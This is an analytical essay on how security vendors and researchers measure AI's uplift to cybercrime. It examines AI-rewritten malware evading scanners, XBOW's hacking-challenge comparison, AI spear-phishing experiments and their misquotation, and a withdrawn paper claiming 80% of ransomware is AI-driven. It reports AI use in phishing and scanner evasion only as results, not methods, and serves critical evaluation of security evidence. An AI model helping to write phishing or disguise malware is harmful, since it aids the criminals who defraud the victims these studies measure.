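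But the 95% is the detection rate for scripts that nobody had tried to disguise. Criminals have long had software that scrambles code to get it past scanners, so the baseline for uplift is the detection rate after scrambling. AI adds five points if scrambling already brings detection down to 30%, but 65 points if scrambling only brings it down to 90%. Simbian does not name the detection tools either. Some tools look for known text and miss almost anything reworded, while others watch what a program does when it runs. A result against the weaker kind would be weak evidence about a company that uses both. A reader would also want to know whether the rewritten scripts still worked, since a scanner that ignores a broken script has not failed.

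The vendor can also get different multiples from the same result by wording it differently. Detection fell from 95% to 25%, a factor of 3.8, while the share of scripts that escaped detection rose from 5% to 75%, a factor of 15.

XBOW, which sells automated penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses), did collect a human baseline. In 2024 it commissioned 104 new capture-the-flag challenges, hacking exercises in which the tester succeeds by retrieving a hidden piece of text. It gave them to its AI system and to five professionals, from a junior tester to a principal tester with more than 20 years' experience. The AI and the principal tester each solved 85%. The next-best human solved 59%, and the five professionals together solved 87.5%. On the hardest challenges the principal tester came first and the AI second.

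The comparison of scores is close to a matched one. Everyone faced the same challenges, and because the challenges were new, neither side could look up the answers. Five people are too few to represent the profession, but the result is good evidence that the AI could match a very strong tester on this kind of problem.

The comparison of times is much weaker. XBOW took 28 minutes, and it gave the testers 40 hours "to solve as many benchmarks as possible". Forty hours was the time allowed, and a tester with unsolved challenges had good reason to use all of it. XBOW does not report when the principal tester solved his last one. If he solved it after 20 hours, he needed only 20 hours to reach the AI's score, and the ratio falls from 86 to 43. Yet later in the same post XBOW writes that the humans "needed" 40 hours. Its chief executive said that the human "took" 40 hours in *XBOW CEO and GitHub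 Copilot Creator Oege de Moor*, a podcast episode from the investor Sequoia Capital. Ziegler (2026) refers to the tester's "40-hour manual assessment" in *We Ran 1,060 Autonomous Attacks. Here's What the Industry Gets Wrong*, a post on XBOW's website.

Elapsed time also favours whichever side can work on more problems at once. XBOW's system uses thousands of short-lived agents, according to Ziegler, so the 28 minutes partly reflect how many computers the company used. Ten testers sharing the challenges would also finish sooner than one. Cost per solved challenge would be a fairer measure for estimating what attackers can afford, but XBOW's post on the experiment does not give it.

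Cobalt, a competitor, has since used AI to solve 103 of the 104 challenges. It told its customers in *We Scored 99% on AI Pentesting Benchmarks* that the score did not matter, because such benchmarks cover only a narrow part of what a real tester looks for. AI can clearly solve these challenges, but better scores cannot correct the 40-hour figure, because that would require timing the people again.

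### What a single success establishes

Vendors can fairly reply that a simulation doesn't need a control group to show that an attack is possible. If a hospital's security plan assumes that an intruder will need at least a day to find and copy patient records, a 25-minute theft on a similar network shows that the plan is unsafe, however long the attackers would have taken without AI. Many security decisions need only this kind of evidence, because defenders have to prepare for possible attacks as well as common ones.

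Even as an existence proof, the 25-minute result is useful to the hospital's managers only if they know that the network resembled theirs, that its defences were switched on, and that no engineer stepped in to help the AI. They also learn more from a demonstration when the event was previously in doubt. Fast data theft was not in doubt, because it already took less than an hour in about a fifth of Unit 42's real cases in 2024. Showing that a novice could complete the whole attack with AI would have been more informative, but Unit 42's researchers were professionals, so their success doesn't show whether a novice could do it.

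One success is also weak evidence of how often an attack works. If an attack works 5% of the time, a team that tries it 50 times has a 92% chance of at least one success to publish. Even if the team's only attempt succeeded, a true success rate as low as 5% would be just compatible with that result at the usual 95% confidence level.

In his post, Ziegler treats evidence that an AI can execute a long attack as evidence that it can do so reliably. He was answering the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 experts, which concluded that AI systems "cannot reliably execute long, multi-stage attack sequences." His counterexamples include a 48-step chain that XBOW's system completed on its own. This shows that an AI can execute a long sequence, but judging reliability requires a count of failures. Ziegler also cites more than 1,060 vulnerabilities that the system submitted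 to HackerOne, a platform where companies invite outsiders to report flaws in their software. Because these flaws were in real systems, they are stronger evidence of capability than any puzzle. His title calls them 1,060 attacks, but the count leaves out every attempt that found nothing. Ziegler acknowledges that XBOW works within an agreed scope, whereas the experts were writing about complete attacks, through to the theft of data.

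A success shows uplift only if people without AI could not have done the task at all. Skilled people already steal data and solve most of XBOW's challenges, so the size of the gain on those tasks depends on their success rate and costs, which an existence proof does not measure.

Whether criminals will use a technique depends on what they gain over their current methods. In February 2025, Unit 42's researchers described malicious use of generative AI as "more evolutionary than revolutionary", and the median time to exfiltration in the company's cases was still two days in 2025. Many thieves may have little reason to work faster. Unit 42 reports that in 2024 intruders spent seven days inside a network before the victim noticed them, so a typical thief who took two days finished well before being detected. Cutting those two days to 25 minutes would have changed the outcome mainly for victims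 who would otherwise have caught the intruder after the first 25 minutes but before the two days were up.

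## Phishing experiments on real people and a misquoted comparison

Phishing is easier to test than ransomware because researchers can send different emails to similar people and count who clicks. Security companies have widely quoted a figure from one such experiment, but they usually leave out the most informative comparison.

### Four kinds of email

Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, in *Evaluating large language models’ ability to automate spear phishing* (2026), tested phishing aimed at particular individuals. They recruited 101 people through flyers and mailing lists around universities, offering a $5 gift card or a donation. Participants named their university and field of work and agreed to receive what the researchers called targeted marketing emails. They learned that the study was about phishing only afterwards. A spreadsheet assigned them at random to one of four groups:

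- Generic phishing. The researchers adapted the text of real spam, which offered a place at a research workshop.
- Human experts. The researchers themselves wrote an email about a research collaboration and sent it to everyone in the group, changing only the name.
- AI. A program built on 2024 models looked up each participant online and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write an individual email.
- AI with human help. The researchers checked the same program's work and corrected it where they saw a need.

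| Emails | People | Clicked | Click rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic phishing | 26 | 3 | 12% | 4% to 29% |
| Human experts | 24 | 13 | 54% | 35% to 72% |
| AI | 26 | 14 | 54% | 35% to 71% |
| AI with human help | 25 | 14 | 56% | 37% to 73% |

The paper states the size of the expert group, and the exact click rates imply the other three. (In one place it swaps the sizes of the two AI groups, but the reported 53.8% for AI alone is 14 out of 26 and can't be a whole number of people out of 25.)

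AI matched the experts but did not beat them, though the groups were too small to measure the difference precisely. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 26 percentage points in the experts' favour to 26 in AI's. Heiding and colleagues chose their sample size to detect large effects, such as the gap between AI and generic phishing. Detecting a ten-point gap between AI and the experts with the usual 80% probability would take around 375 people in each group.

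A formatting mistake makes the expert result harder to interpret. In 11 of the 24 expert emails, the link spread over the rest of the message instead of covering a few words. Eight of those 11 people clicked, compared with five of the 13 who got the email as intended. If the mistake attracted clicks, a correctly formatted expert email would have had a click rate closer to 38%, and AI would have done better than the experts. With so few people, the difference could also be due to chance.

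The experts used much less information about their targets than the AI did. Their single email relied on everyone being a student or researcher, while the AI could mention a person's own projects. About 40% of the responses in the AI groups gave personalisation as a reason for trusting the email, compared with about 20% in the expert group and none in the generic group. But the extra personalisation did not measurably increase clicks.

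The click rates probably overstate what a criminal would get. The participants had signed up to receive emails related to their work and had supplied details that helped the program find the right person. Heiding and colleagues had expected fewer than 5% to click on the generic email, but 12% did. In the study by Czybik and colleagues, emails personalised by humans got more than twice as many clicks as those personalised by AI, so even the finding that AI does as well as a human writer may depend on the study's design.

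Random assignment made the four groups of recipients comparable, but it could not make the attackers comparable, because the same team wrote the expert email and built the AI program. The experiment therefore measures how people respond to four sets of emails, and provides little evidence of how much better a typical criminal would do with AI.

Heiding and colleagues also tested AI as a defence. Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged all 51 AI-written emails from the experiment as suspicious, while GPT-4o flagged only 15%. Across a larger collection, Claude caught about 97% of phishing emails and raised no false alarms. But that collection included only 18 legitimate emails. A filter that wrongly flagged 15% of legitimate emails, too many for an office to use, would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of flagging none of the 18.

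### Where the 50-fold profit comes from

AI's clear advantage was in labour. Two of the researchers investigated four targets and wrote the emails by hand, which took about 34 minutes per target. Checking and correcting the AI's work took 2 minutes 41 seconds, which is 92% less. The fully automated version cost about four cents per email in fees to AI companies.

Heiding and colleagues also concluded that AI could make large phishing campaigns up to 50 times as profitable. Nobody earned or lost money in the experiment, so this figure comes from a computed model:

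profit per hour = emails per hour × (click rate × q × payoff − cost per email) − hourly wage

q is the chance that a click earns the phisher money, and the wage is what the phisher could earn in an ordinary job. Of the numbers that describe victims, only the click rates come from the experiment. The $136 payoff is an industry estimate. The researchers found no credible measurements of q, so they used the rates at which visitors to legitimate websites become customers: 0.6% in real estate, 7.9% in food and drink, and a median of 2.35% across industries. q is therefore an assumption about how people behave, like Simbian's click rates, although Heiding and colleagues publish its values and sources.

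Since AI and the experts had almost the same click rate, the gap in profit comes from time. The model allows 30 minutes for each expert email and one minute for each AI email, so AI brings in about 30 times as much revenue per hour. Subtracting costs then changes the multiple a great deal. For a phisher whose alternative is the global average wage of $2.25, the results are:

| Chance that a click pays (q) | Experts, profit per hour | AI, profit per hour | AI ÷ experts |
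|---|---|---|---|
| 7.9% | $9.40 | $341.90 | 36 |
| 2.35% | $1.20 | $98.00 | 82 |
| 0.6% | −$1.40 | $21.10 | none |

In the last row the experts lose money, so no multiple exists. At US wages they also lose money for every value of q. A ratio of profits becomes very large when the smaller profit is close to zero, so "50 times" is less informative than the hourly figures.

The figure of 30 minutes per email also doesn't match the experiment, where the experts wrote one email for the whole group. Spread over 24 people, 30 minutes is 75 seconds each. At the highest value of q, that would raise the experts' profit from $9.40 to about $277 an hour, not far below AI's $342. Heiding and colleagues argue that a shared email worked only because everyone was at a university, and that a more varied group would need many versions, which seems right. AI's cost advantage should then be large for mixed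 groups of targets but may be modest where one message suits everybody, as it might for the staff of a single firm.

The researchers put the labour of building their program at 260 hours, or $16,120. To recover that cost, a phisher would have to target about 2,800 people at the highest q and about 46,000 at the lowest. The model leaves out the work of turning clicks into money. An AI sending one email a minute would generate about 32 clicks an hour, and a person or program would have to exploit each one. Heiding and colleagues acknowledge that this omission probably makes phishing look more profitable than it is.

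### How the experts dropped out

The team released a first version of the study in November 2024, and security companies soon began citing it. CrowdStrike's *2025 Global Threat Report* (2025) cites it when comparing a 54% click rate for AI-generated messages with 12% for "likely human-written phishing messages". That phrase is defensible, since the 12% figure is for generic emails taken from real spam, which people had probably written. But CrowdStrike leaves out the emails written by human experts, which also got 54%. Just before the comparison, it writes that language models produce phishing content "at least as well as humans", which is much closer to what the study found.

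Other accounts dropped the word "likely". In *Five Big Takeaways From CrowdStrike’s 2025 Threat Report* (2025), the trade publication CRN attributes the 12% to "a human-composed email". The law firm Morgan Lewis uses "human-generated attempts" in *Key Takeaways from the CrowdStrike Global Threat Report 2025*. CrowdStrike also dropped "likely" in *How adversaries are using GenAI for social engineering attacks*, which describes AI emails as "vastly outperforming the 12% click rate of human-crafted phishing attempts". In the published paper, Heiding and colleagues use "human-crafted" for the expert emails, which had a 54% click rate, so CrowdStrike applied that group's name to the lowest click rate in the study.

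Microsoft (2025) worded the comparison better in its annual *Digital Defense Report*, which compares a 54% click rate with 12% for "standard attempts" and calls the difference a 4.5x increase. But the report doesn't mention the experts either, and it cites the study two sentences later, for the claim about profits, so readers who want to check the click rates have to guess that they come from the same study.

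Microsoft's *AI's double-edged influence* (2025), an infographic based on that publication, displays the 54% and the 4.5 without naming the study. In an endnote, Microsoft attributes all data to its own incident response team unless otherwise stated. A reader could reasonably conclude from this that Microsoft had counted clicks on criminals' emails, but the figure came from 26 volunteers at universities. PC Gamer then completed the change of baseline with a headline that people are falling for AI phishing attempts "4.5x more often than human ones". Simbian has also repeated the comparison in a graphic.

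With uplift written as a ratio, the effect of changing the baseline is easy to see:

- AI against generic phishing: 54% ÷ 12% = 4.5
- AI against human experts: 54% ÷ 54% = 1
- Human experts against generic phishing: 54% ÷ 12% = 4.5

The last line shows that the fourfold gain did not require AI, since a better-targeted email written by a person achieved the same gain. The 4.5 is also much less precise than it looks, because it depends on three clicks in the generic group. The actual counts give a ratio of 4.7, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1.5 to 14, and one more click on a generic email would have lowered the ratio to 3.5.

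The 4.5 figure is still relevant to a criminal who sends generic spam today and would never spend half an hour on each target, but might use AI to send personalized emails. Generic spam is the right baseline for that person, and the gain could be even larger than 4.5 because Heiding and colleagues discarded generic emails that spam filters had blocked in trial runs. But the criminal would need a program like theirs, and they stress that downloading a model and prompting it does not provide one. The experiment also did not test emails that ordinary people had written for individual targets without AI. If a moderately careful amateur could get 40% of recipients to click, the uplift for amateurs would be about 1.3.

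### Tests on employees

Some vendors have compared human and AI phishing emails by sending them to employees who had not volunteered for a study. In 2023, IBM tested an email by its professional phishing testers against one by ChatGPT. The testers researched a healthcare company and wrote about its recently launched staff wellness programme, while ChatGPT, given five prompts, wrote about career advancement. SecurityWeek gives the sample as 800 employees for each email, and the ABA Banking Journal reports that 14% clicked on the human email and 11% on ChatGPT's. Employees also reported the AI email as suspicious more often.

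The gap of three percentage points has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.2 to 6.2, which just includes zero, so the gap could be chance. A bigger sample of employees would have narrowed the interval, but the main problem is that each side wrote only one email. The hospital experiment showed that a message's subject alone can change its click rate many times over. IBM found that one wellness email did slightly better than one career email, which is weak evidence about human and AI writers in general.

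IBM's comparison of 16 hours with five minutes is also mismatched. The 16 hours is the time the team usually spends building a phishing email. The five minutes excludes the "systematic process of experimentation and refinement" that produced the testers' five prompts, and the person in charge had nearly a decade of experience. A novice might have needed longer or produced something worse.

Three organisations agreed to take part, but two withdrew after seeing the emails because they expected too many of their employees to click. If they were right, the test lost the organisations where click rates would have been highest. This makes 11% and 14% less reliable as typical rates, but it affects the comparison between the two emails less, since both went to employees of the same company. The test is now mainly of historical interest as evidence about AI, because the ChatGPT of 2023 was far weaker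 than current models.

Hoxhunt, which trains companies' staff to recognise phishing, has compared AI with human phishing writers over a longer period. Its *AI-Powered Phishing Outperforms Elite Red Teams in 2025* (2025) compares mock attacks written by its AI with those written by its red teams of human specialists. The table shows the share of recipients who clicked.

| Test | AI | Human red teams | AI ÷ human |
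|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2.9% | 4.2% | 0.69 |
| November 2024 | 2.1% | 2.3% | 0.91 |
| March 2025 | 2.78% | 2.25% | 1.24 |

Hoxhunt summarises this as a 55% improvement in AI relative to humans. It adds the 31% by which AI trailed in 2023 to the 24% by which it led in 2025. Dividing the 2025 ratio of AI to human click rates by the 2023 ratio gives an improvement of about 79%. Neither number measures progress in AI alone, because AI's click rate was slightly lower in 2025 than in 2023. The ratio rose because the click rate for human-written emails nearly halved.

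Hoxhunt points out that the 2023 test also used a different method. ChatGPT and the red teams each wrote an attack from the same prompt. By November 2024 Hoxhunt had built an AI agent that received details about each user, such as role and country, and its staff kept refining it. The change between November and March is more informative because the broad design stayed the same. The AI's rate rose by about a third, while the red teams' rate hardly moved. In November the AI did better than the red teams against beginners but worse against people with more than six months of training. In March it did at least as well as the red teams against users at every skill level.

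Some of the AI's emails were improved versions of attacks that humans had written. Hoxhunt does not separate those emails from the ones the AI invented, so the 2.78% mixes results from AI alone with results from AI building on human work. The humans also may not have had the same information about each recipient. Hoxhunt writes that the agent replaced its usual attack libraries, which suggests that the human-written emails were templates for many users. If so, some of the AI's lead came from tailoring each message, which a human could also do, but more slowly.

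The size of these tests does make their results more precise. Hoxhunt's agent sent 70,000 emails in each of the two later rounds, so its March click rate has a sampling error of about 0.12 percentage points either way. Heiding and colleagues' study was too small to detect the agent's lead of 0.53 points, or about five extra clicks per 1,000 emails. The large samples also let Hoxhunt compare beginners with trained staff. Another strength is that the recipients were employees reading ordinary work email.

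But Hoxhunt doesn't give the number of human-written emails. Chance is an implausible explanation for the lead if there were also 70,000 of them, but the lead would be within sampling error if there were only 2,000. Hoxhunt also doesn't report how many distinct messages it sent, and 70,000 copies of a few templates would reveal little about how other templates would perform. Nor does it explain how it decided which users received which kind of email. If the AI emails went to more new customers, or arrived in a busier week, a larger sample would not remove that bias.

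These tests also measured nothing after the click, which is only one step toward a loss. Neither company reports how many people then entered a password, and Heiding and colleagues, whose links led to a survey, list what happens after the click as future work.

### How far the setting changes the result

The click rates for AI-written emails in these studies were 54% among university volunteers, 11% at IBM's healthcare company and 2.78% among Hoxhunt's customers, a nearly twentyfold range. The rates for human-written emails varied just as widely, from 54% to 2.25%. Within each study, however, the AI rate was about 0.8 to 1.2 times the human rate. The models, messages and years all differed, so the setting cannot account for the whole range. Still, using the 54% rate for trained office staff would produce a much larger error than using the rate for human-written emails in place of the AI rate.

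Click rates don't carry over from one setting to another, and the November 2024 round at Hoxhunt gives a reason to doubt that ratios do. The AI beat the red teams against beginners but lost to them against experienced users, so the overall ratio of 0.91 averages groups whose own ratios were on opposite sides of 1. A company full of new recruits and a company with well-trained staff could therefore have run the same test that month and reached opposite conclusions about whether AI or a human writes the more dangerous email.

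## Commercial interest and selective publication

Microsoft quoted correct figures from the phishing experiment but gave a misleading picture by leaving out the human experts' emails. A company's interests can shape what it publishes without anyone stating a falsehood, both when it chooses what to quote and at earlier stages.

### How an interest can shape a true result

Researchers have studied the problem most closely in medicine, where drug makers often pay for the trials of their own products. Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017) lists the stages at which a sponsor can influence a study, from the framing of the question to the "spin" in the conclusions. Sismondo (2021), in *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, adds that companies can choose the comparison treatment, the doses,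 the patients, the length of the trial and the endpoint (the outcome the trial measures).

What companies find when they study AI misuse depends partly on which questions they ask. A company will probably find that AI can write a convincing phishing email, but it may get no clear answer if it asks whether AI has increased phishing losses. The choice of comparison matters just as much. Unit 42, for example, compared a laboratory run with the median of real break-ins.

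A study can also stop at a convenient point, as when a phishing test counts clicks and stops measuring before any money is lost. A tester can stop collecting data once the result looks good. Suppose AI makes no difference, and the tester sends emails in five equal batches, checks the results so far after each one, and stops as soon as they are statistically significant. The chance of a false finding is then about 14% instead of the usual 5%, and a reader who sees only the final counts can't tell that the tester used this stopping rule.

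Companies decide whether to publish a result as well as how to word it, as when CrowdStrike's account described generic spam as "human-crafted" phishing. A publication filter is a publisher's tendency to release some results and hold back others. Sismondo describes its effect on the evidence for antidepressants. Companies had to submit their trials to regulators, so researchers could compare the full set with the trials published in medical journals. Positive trials were much more likely to be published, sometimes more than once, which made the drugs look more effective than they were. AI and security companies have no general duty to submit their misuse tests to anyone, so outsiders usually can't make that comparison.

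### How 80% of ransomware attacks became "AI-driven"

In *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race: When 80% of Ransomware Attacks are AI-Driven*, Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues (April 2025) attributed 80.83% of some 2,800 ransomware incidents to AI. The working paper came from a research programme at the MIT Sloan School of Management and from Safe Security, a company that sells software for measuring cyber risk.

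Siegel and colleagues calculated the percentage by labelling eight ransomware groups as AI-enabled and counting every attack by those groups, rather than by examining 2,800 attacks for signs of AI. If a group had used a chatbot once, to polish a ransom note, all its attacks that year would have counted. Readers can recalculate the figure from the paper's tables.

| Group | Attacks in 2023 | Attacks in 2024 | Counted as AI-enabled |
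|---|---|---|---|
| LockBit | 1,151 | 815 | yes |
| RansomHub | 117 | 548 | yes |
| Akira | 250 | 314 | yes |
| BlackBasta | 223 | 189 | yes |
| ALPHV (BlackCat) | 346 | 155 | yes |
| Cactus | 102 | 93 | yes |
| DragonForce | 39 | 84 | yes |
| FunkSec | 34 | 74 | yes |
| Play | 344 | 340 | no |
| Medusa | 145 | 199 | no |
| All ten | 2,751 | 2,811 | |
| Share counted as AI-enabled | 82.2% | 80.8% | |

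The paper describes its 2,811 incidents as those recorded in 2023 and 2024, but that number is the 2024 total for these ten groups alone, so the denominator excludes every other ransomware gang. The paper's table also lists these ten as the top ten "AI-associated" groups, so by that table the share should have been 100%. Elsewhere the paper makes a different claim, that the ten account for almost 80% of all ransomware attacks. If that were correct, the eight labelled groups would have carried out about 65% of attacks.

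Applying the same labels to the 2023 column gives 82.2%, slightly more than in 2024. The labels have no dates, so the method can't detect whether criminals used more or less AI in 2024.

The figure therefore depends on the labels, especially a few of them. Without LockBit's label, it drops by 29 percentage points to 52%. LockBit, RansomHub, ALPHV and BlackBasta together make up three quarters of the "AI-enabled" attacks, and the paper supports their labels by citing advisories from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. According to Gooding (2025), in *Security Community Slams MIT-linked Report Claiming AI Powers 80% of Ransomware*, none of the cited advisories mentions AI. For Akira, the paper cites a web page whose title describes the group as "poised to unleash AI-driven attacks in 2025", but a forecast can't show how Akira carried out its attacks in 2024. The source for FunkSec,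 from the security company Check Point, does describe that group as "powered by AI" in its title, but counting only FunkSec's attacks would give a figure of 2.6%.

TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* (2025) reports that Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher who monitors many of the groups, called the paper "absolutely ridiculous" and said it gave no evidence for describing almost every major ransomware group as using AI. He also disputed specific examples, including the paper's claim that the gang REvil used AI to set its ransom demands. He said that the cited sources contain no such claim and that REvil was operating before the boom in generative AI.

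Marcus Hutchins, the researcher known for halting the 2017 WannaCry outbreak, criticized the paper's method. He said that it counted a group as having "used AI" if the group was known to use AI for anything at all, and that it never explained how its authors had decided this. He had tracked many of the groups himself and said that they did not use AI. He added that several of the gangs cited in the paper had died out before 2023, one of them before the first GPT model.

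Some of these objections are stronger than others. The paper lists the defunct gangs among its examples of AI-powered ransomware, but they contribute nothing to the 80.83%, since all eight labelled groups have attacks listed for 2024. Their inclusion does show how loosely the paper used the term. It also calls WannaCry AI-powered malware, though WannaCry spread a year before the first GPT model appeared. Beaumont's and Hutchins's statements that the groups did not use AI are weaker than their criticism of the method, because investigators see what an intruder did inside a network and may be unable to tell whether a chatbot helped with an email or a script beforehand. But Siegel and colleagues claimed that the groups did use AI, so it was up to them to support that claim.

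### The authors' ties and the withdrawal

The title page shows that two of the four authors worked at Safe Security, one of them as co-founder. It does not mention that the company's website lists the lead author, Michael Siegel, on its technical advisory board. The World Economic Forum's company profile, *Safe Security*, describes the firm's software as predicting break-ins with algorithms "co-developed with MIT". When the paper recommends automated, AI-driven risk measurement, it cites a Safe Security blog post about the company's product.

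The MIT programme's research is "primarily funded by consortium members", according to Cybersecurity at MIT Sloan's *Join Us*. Membership costs companies $45,000 a year and lets them comment on research in progress. Advisory members pay $120,000 a year and can take part in projects of mutual interest. Techzine reports that Safe Security was funding the collaboration. Such arrangements are common in business schools, and none of this proves that the company asked for a high number. However, a high number was clearly useful to Safe Security, because its software quantifies cyber risk.

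MIT's name helped spread the claim. In September, Sivesind (2025) told readers of a trade publication in *When Ransomware Meets AI* that the statistic "isn't theoretical" and that AI had powered more than 2,272 attacks. Beaumont's criticism spread in late October, and by the 31st MIT had taken the paper offline, more than six months after the date on it. MIT left a note in its place saying that the paper was "being updated based on some recent reviews". MIT Sloan also rewrote its article about the research, now titled *AI cyberattacks and three pillars for defense* (Church), and added an editor's note about the removed references.

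Siegel replied that the paper's main points were that the use of AI in ransomware is increasing, that "we should find a way to measure it", and that companies can prepare now. The second point implies that the paper had not measured AI's role when it reported one in 80.83% of attacks. As of 1 December 2026, the public publication list in Cybersecurity at MIT Sloan's *CAMS Research Framework* included no revised version, although the programme reserves its current white papers for members.

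The authors' ties to companies are a reason to check the labels, but the number is doubtful because the check showed that the labelling is faulty. It would be just as faulty if the authors had no such ties.

### Sponsorship bias in medicine

Judging how much commercial interest matters in general requires comparing many sponsored studies with many independent ones, because one suspicious paper can't show a general effect. Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, made this comparison for drugs and medical devices. Its *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017) drew on 75 papers that had compared sponsored and independent studies.

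A Cochrane review found that industry-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as other studies to find that the sponsor's product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37), and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). If half of the other studies were favourable on each measure, about 64% of the sponsored studies would find the product effective and 67% would reach a favourable conclusion. Cochrane rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for the first ratio and low for the second.

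Cochrane found no difference between sponsored and other studies in how they assigned patients to groups or followed them up, and the sponsored studies more often had satisfactory blinding, which keeps people from knowing who received which treatment. Its reviewers concluded that standard checklists for study quality do not detect the industry bias. A reader who finds no fault in a vendor's method therefore still has reason for a little doubt.

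Sismondo infers from the ratios that industry funding biases trials, because nothing suggests that other funders push results in one direction. That inference is slightly hasty, because companies abandon many unpromising drugs early, so the drugs that reach a sponsored trial may be better on average. But Cochrane also compared the studies' conclusions with their own results, and the two agreed less often in sponsored studies, with a ratio of 0.83 (0.70 to 0.98). Better drugs can't explain that gap, because each study's conclusions were compared with results for the same drug.

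Later figures show the same pattern. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found that results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials with only industry funding and 80% of those with mixed funding. The paper reports this as an odds ratio of 2.9, which sounds larger than the difference it describes, because 92% is only 1.15 times 80%. Trials with an available full protocol were not noticeably less likely to favour the sponsor (90%, against 84% of the rest). These were the most cited trials, and journals and readers prefer successes, so the high percentages don't represent medicine as a whole.

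The mechanisms apply to AI misuse better than the numbers do. The ratio of 1.27 measures how often a result is favourable, not how exaggerated it is, so dividing Unit 42's factor of 100 by 1.27 would be meaningless. The right correction is probably larger anyway, because drug companies face regulators and usually need a control group, while a security company can publish a single run with no comparison. Nobody has measured the ratio for AI misuse. Doing so would take many independent studies of the questions that vendors have studied, and those studies don't exist. Cochrane's finding about mismatched conclusions probably applies best, since the accounts of the phishing experiment also drew a conclusion that the data did not support.

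### What goes wrong in surveys of cybercrime losses

Some bad numbers need no commercial interest to produce them. Florêncio and Herley (2011), in *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys*, examined estimates of how much money cybercrime costs, which researchers often obtain by asking a sample of people what they lost and scaling up the answers. In Florêncio and Herley's notation, simplified here, the calculation is

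estimated total loss = (population ÷ number of respondents) × sum of reported losses

Suppose a survey of 2,000 people is used to estimate losses in a country of 250 million adults. Each answer then stands for 125,000 people. If one respondent types $20,000 instead of $200, the national estimate rises by about $2.5 billion. Nobody can report a loss below zero, so no equally large error in the other direction can cancel it. Florêncio and Herley found that in most such surveys a minority of very high answers dominated the estimate, and one or two answers sometimes made up more than half of it.

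Refusals to answer add to the problem because victims are rare. If 1% of the population has lost money and victims are twice as willing to answer as everyone else, victims make up almost 2% of respondents, and the estimate nearly doubles even if everyone tells the truth. The paper's verdict was that "no faith whatever" can be placed in the surveys' findings. Adam Shostack, a colleague who quotes it in his blog post *Sex, Lies & Cybercrime Surveys* (Shostack + Friends Blog, 2011), agreed with most of this but wanted to make a small exception.

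For misuse risk, this criticism applies most directly to estimates of the harm per successful attack. If a survey overstates the average loss tenfold, the estimate of expected harm will be ten times too high, even if the estimate of AI's uplift is perfect. The criticism doesn't apply to loss figures from bank records or insurance claims, which have other gaps but don't extrapolate from one person's memory to thousands of other people.

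Opinion surveys have a different weakness. Gooding describes a CrowdStrike-sponsored survey of 1,100 security leaders, in which 38% named AI-enabled ransomware as their top concern. Each respondent counts once, so no single answer can dominate the result. But the 38% measures worry, some of which may have come from vendors' publications. The 80.83% figure is closer to the loss surveys, because one unverified judgement about LockBit was applied to 815 attacks.

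Commercial interest can still affect which of these errors go uncorrected. A company that sells protection has more reason to recheck a loss estimate that looks too low than one that looks too high.

### Which way the interest points

Commercial interest usually pushes security companies toward overstating the threat. Customers buy more protection when the threat looks larger, so an honest mistake that exaggerates it does the company little harm and may bring in business. But a company that hires out human testers has something to gain when people beat AI, as they narrowly did in IBM's phishing test. Security companies also sometimes publish sober statements, as Unit 42 did about criminals' use of generative AI, and these deserve extra weight because they go against the company's interest. Florêncio and Herley's work deserves extra weight for the same reason, because they worked for Microsoft,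 which sells security products.

AI developers have reasons to want both alarming and reassuring results. An alarming result advertises the product, because a company with software to protect may want to buy a model that can find weaknesses experts missed. It may also support rules the developer favours, such as mandatory testing that large companies can afford more easily than small ones. A reassuring result makes it easier to release a model and calms customers, insurers and legislators.

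A developer's incentives to play down risk and to promote capability don't cancel out, because they affect different documents. A developer might write in a pre-launch safety report that its model adds little to what attackers can already do, then write in a sales post a week later that the model solves most expert-level hacking exercises. Both statements could be true, since the first is about uplift and the second is about capability, but a reader who sees only one gets a one-sided view.

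Readers therefore have to work out the likely direction of bias for each publication, starting with what the developer stood to gain or lose at the time. If a finding of high uplift would delay a launch, the developer has an incentive to report less uplift, which makes a report of high uplift more believable. The incentive is reversed when the finding appears in an announcement of a new security product. It also depends on whose model was tested, because a developer that sells access to its own models has less to lose from a frightening result about a competitor's freely downloadable one.

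Developers that report misuse they have caught benefit most from cases that combine a frightening attack with a successful intervention. *AI Vendor Threat Research And Cybersecurity's Cynicism Problem*, by Forrester, a research firm that advises companies on technology, calls such disclosures marketing, designed to show that the developer detected the activity, stopped it and set up safeguards. The disclosures also let developers demonstrate that they can regulate themselves. They can't include attacks that the developer never noticed, and developers have less reason to publicize attacks they noticed too late.

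### Objections to discounting vendors' results

A commercial motive doesn't refute a result, and this matters most when the method is open to inspection. XBOW had good reason to want its AI to match a top tester, but anyone can see that both sides attempted the same challenges. Its 40-hour figure would be just as misleading if a charity had published it. Motive matters more when the reader has to guess at hidden choices, such as the number of runs behind Unit 42's 25 minutes, because a company with something to sell has a reason to report its fastest run, while a disinterested laboratory might have reported a typical one.

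Fear of losing customers' trust is a good safeguard against exaggeration to the extent that somebody else can check a vendor's claim and customers hear about the outcome. The ransomware paper partly supports this, since public ridicule led to its withdrawal. But the withdrawal took more than six months, during which the trade press repeated the paper's number. It happened only because outsiders such as Beaumont and Hutchins tracked the same gangs, whereas outsiders can't rerun a test on a private network.

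Forrester's stronger argument is that only the companies that run language models can see attackers using them. That is a good reason to read their reports, and Forrester is right that teams which dismiss them as hype may miss useful warnings. But exclusive access also makes it harder for outsiders to notice what a company has left out, so it isn't a reason to accept the reports at face value. Forrester has a commercial interest too, since its article recommends the firm's own security framework. Gooding, on the other side, published her criticism on the website of Socket, which sells security software. Their arguments deserve the same scrutiny as the vendors' results.

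Whether an uncertain warning is worth acting on depends on how much the precaution costs. Suppose a hospital receives ten warnings from vendors and expects only one to be right, but doesn't know which. If each precaution costs $5,000 and the right one prevents a $500,000 loss, the hospital should act on all ten, for $50,000. If each costs $100,000, acting on all ten costs $1 million, twice what it saves, so the hospital needs better evidence before spending anything.

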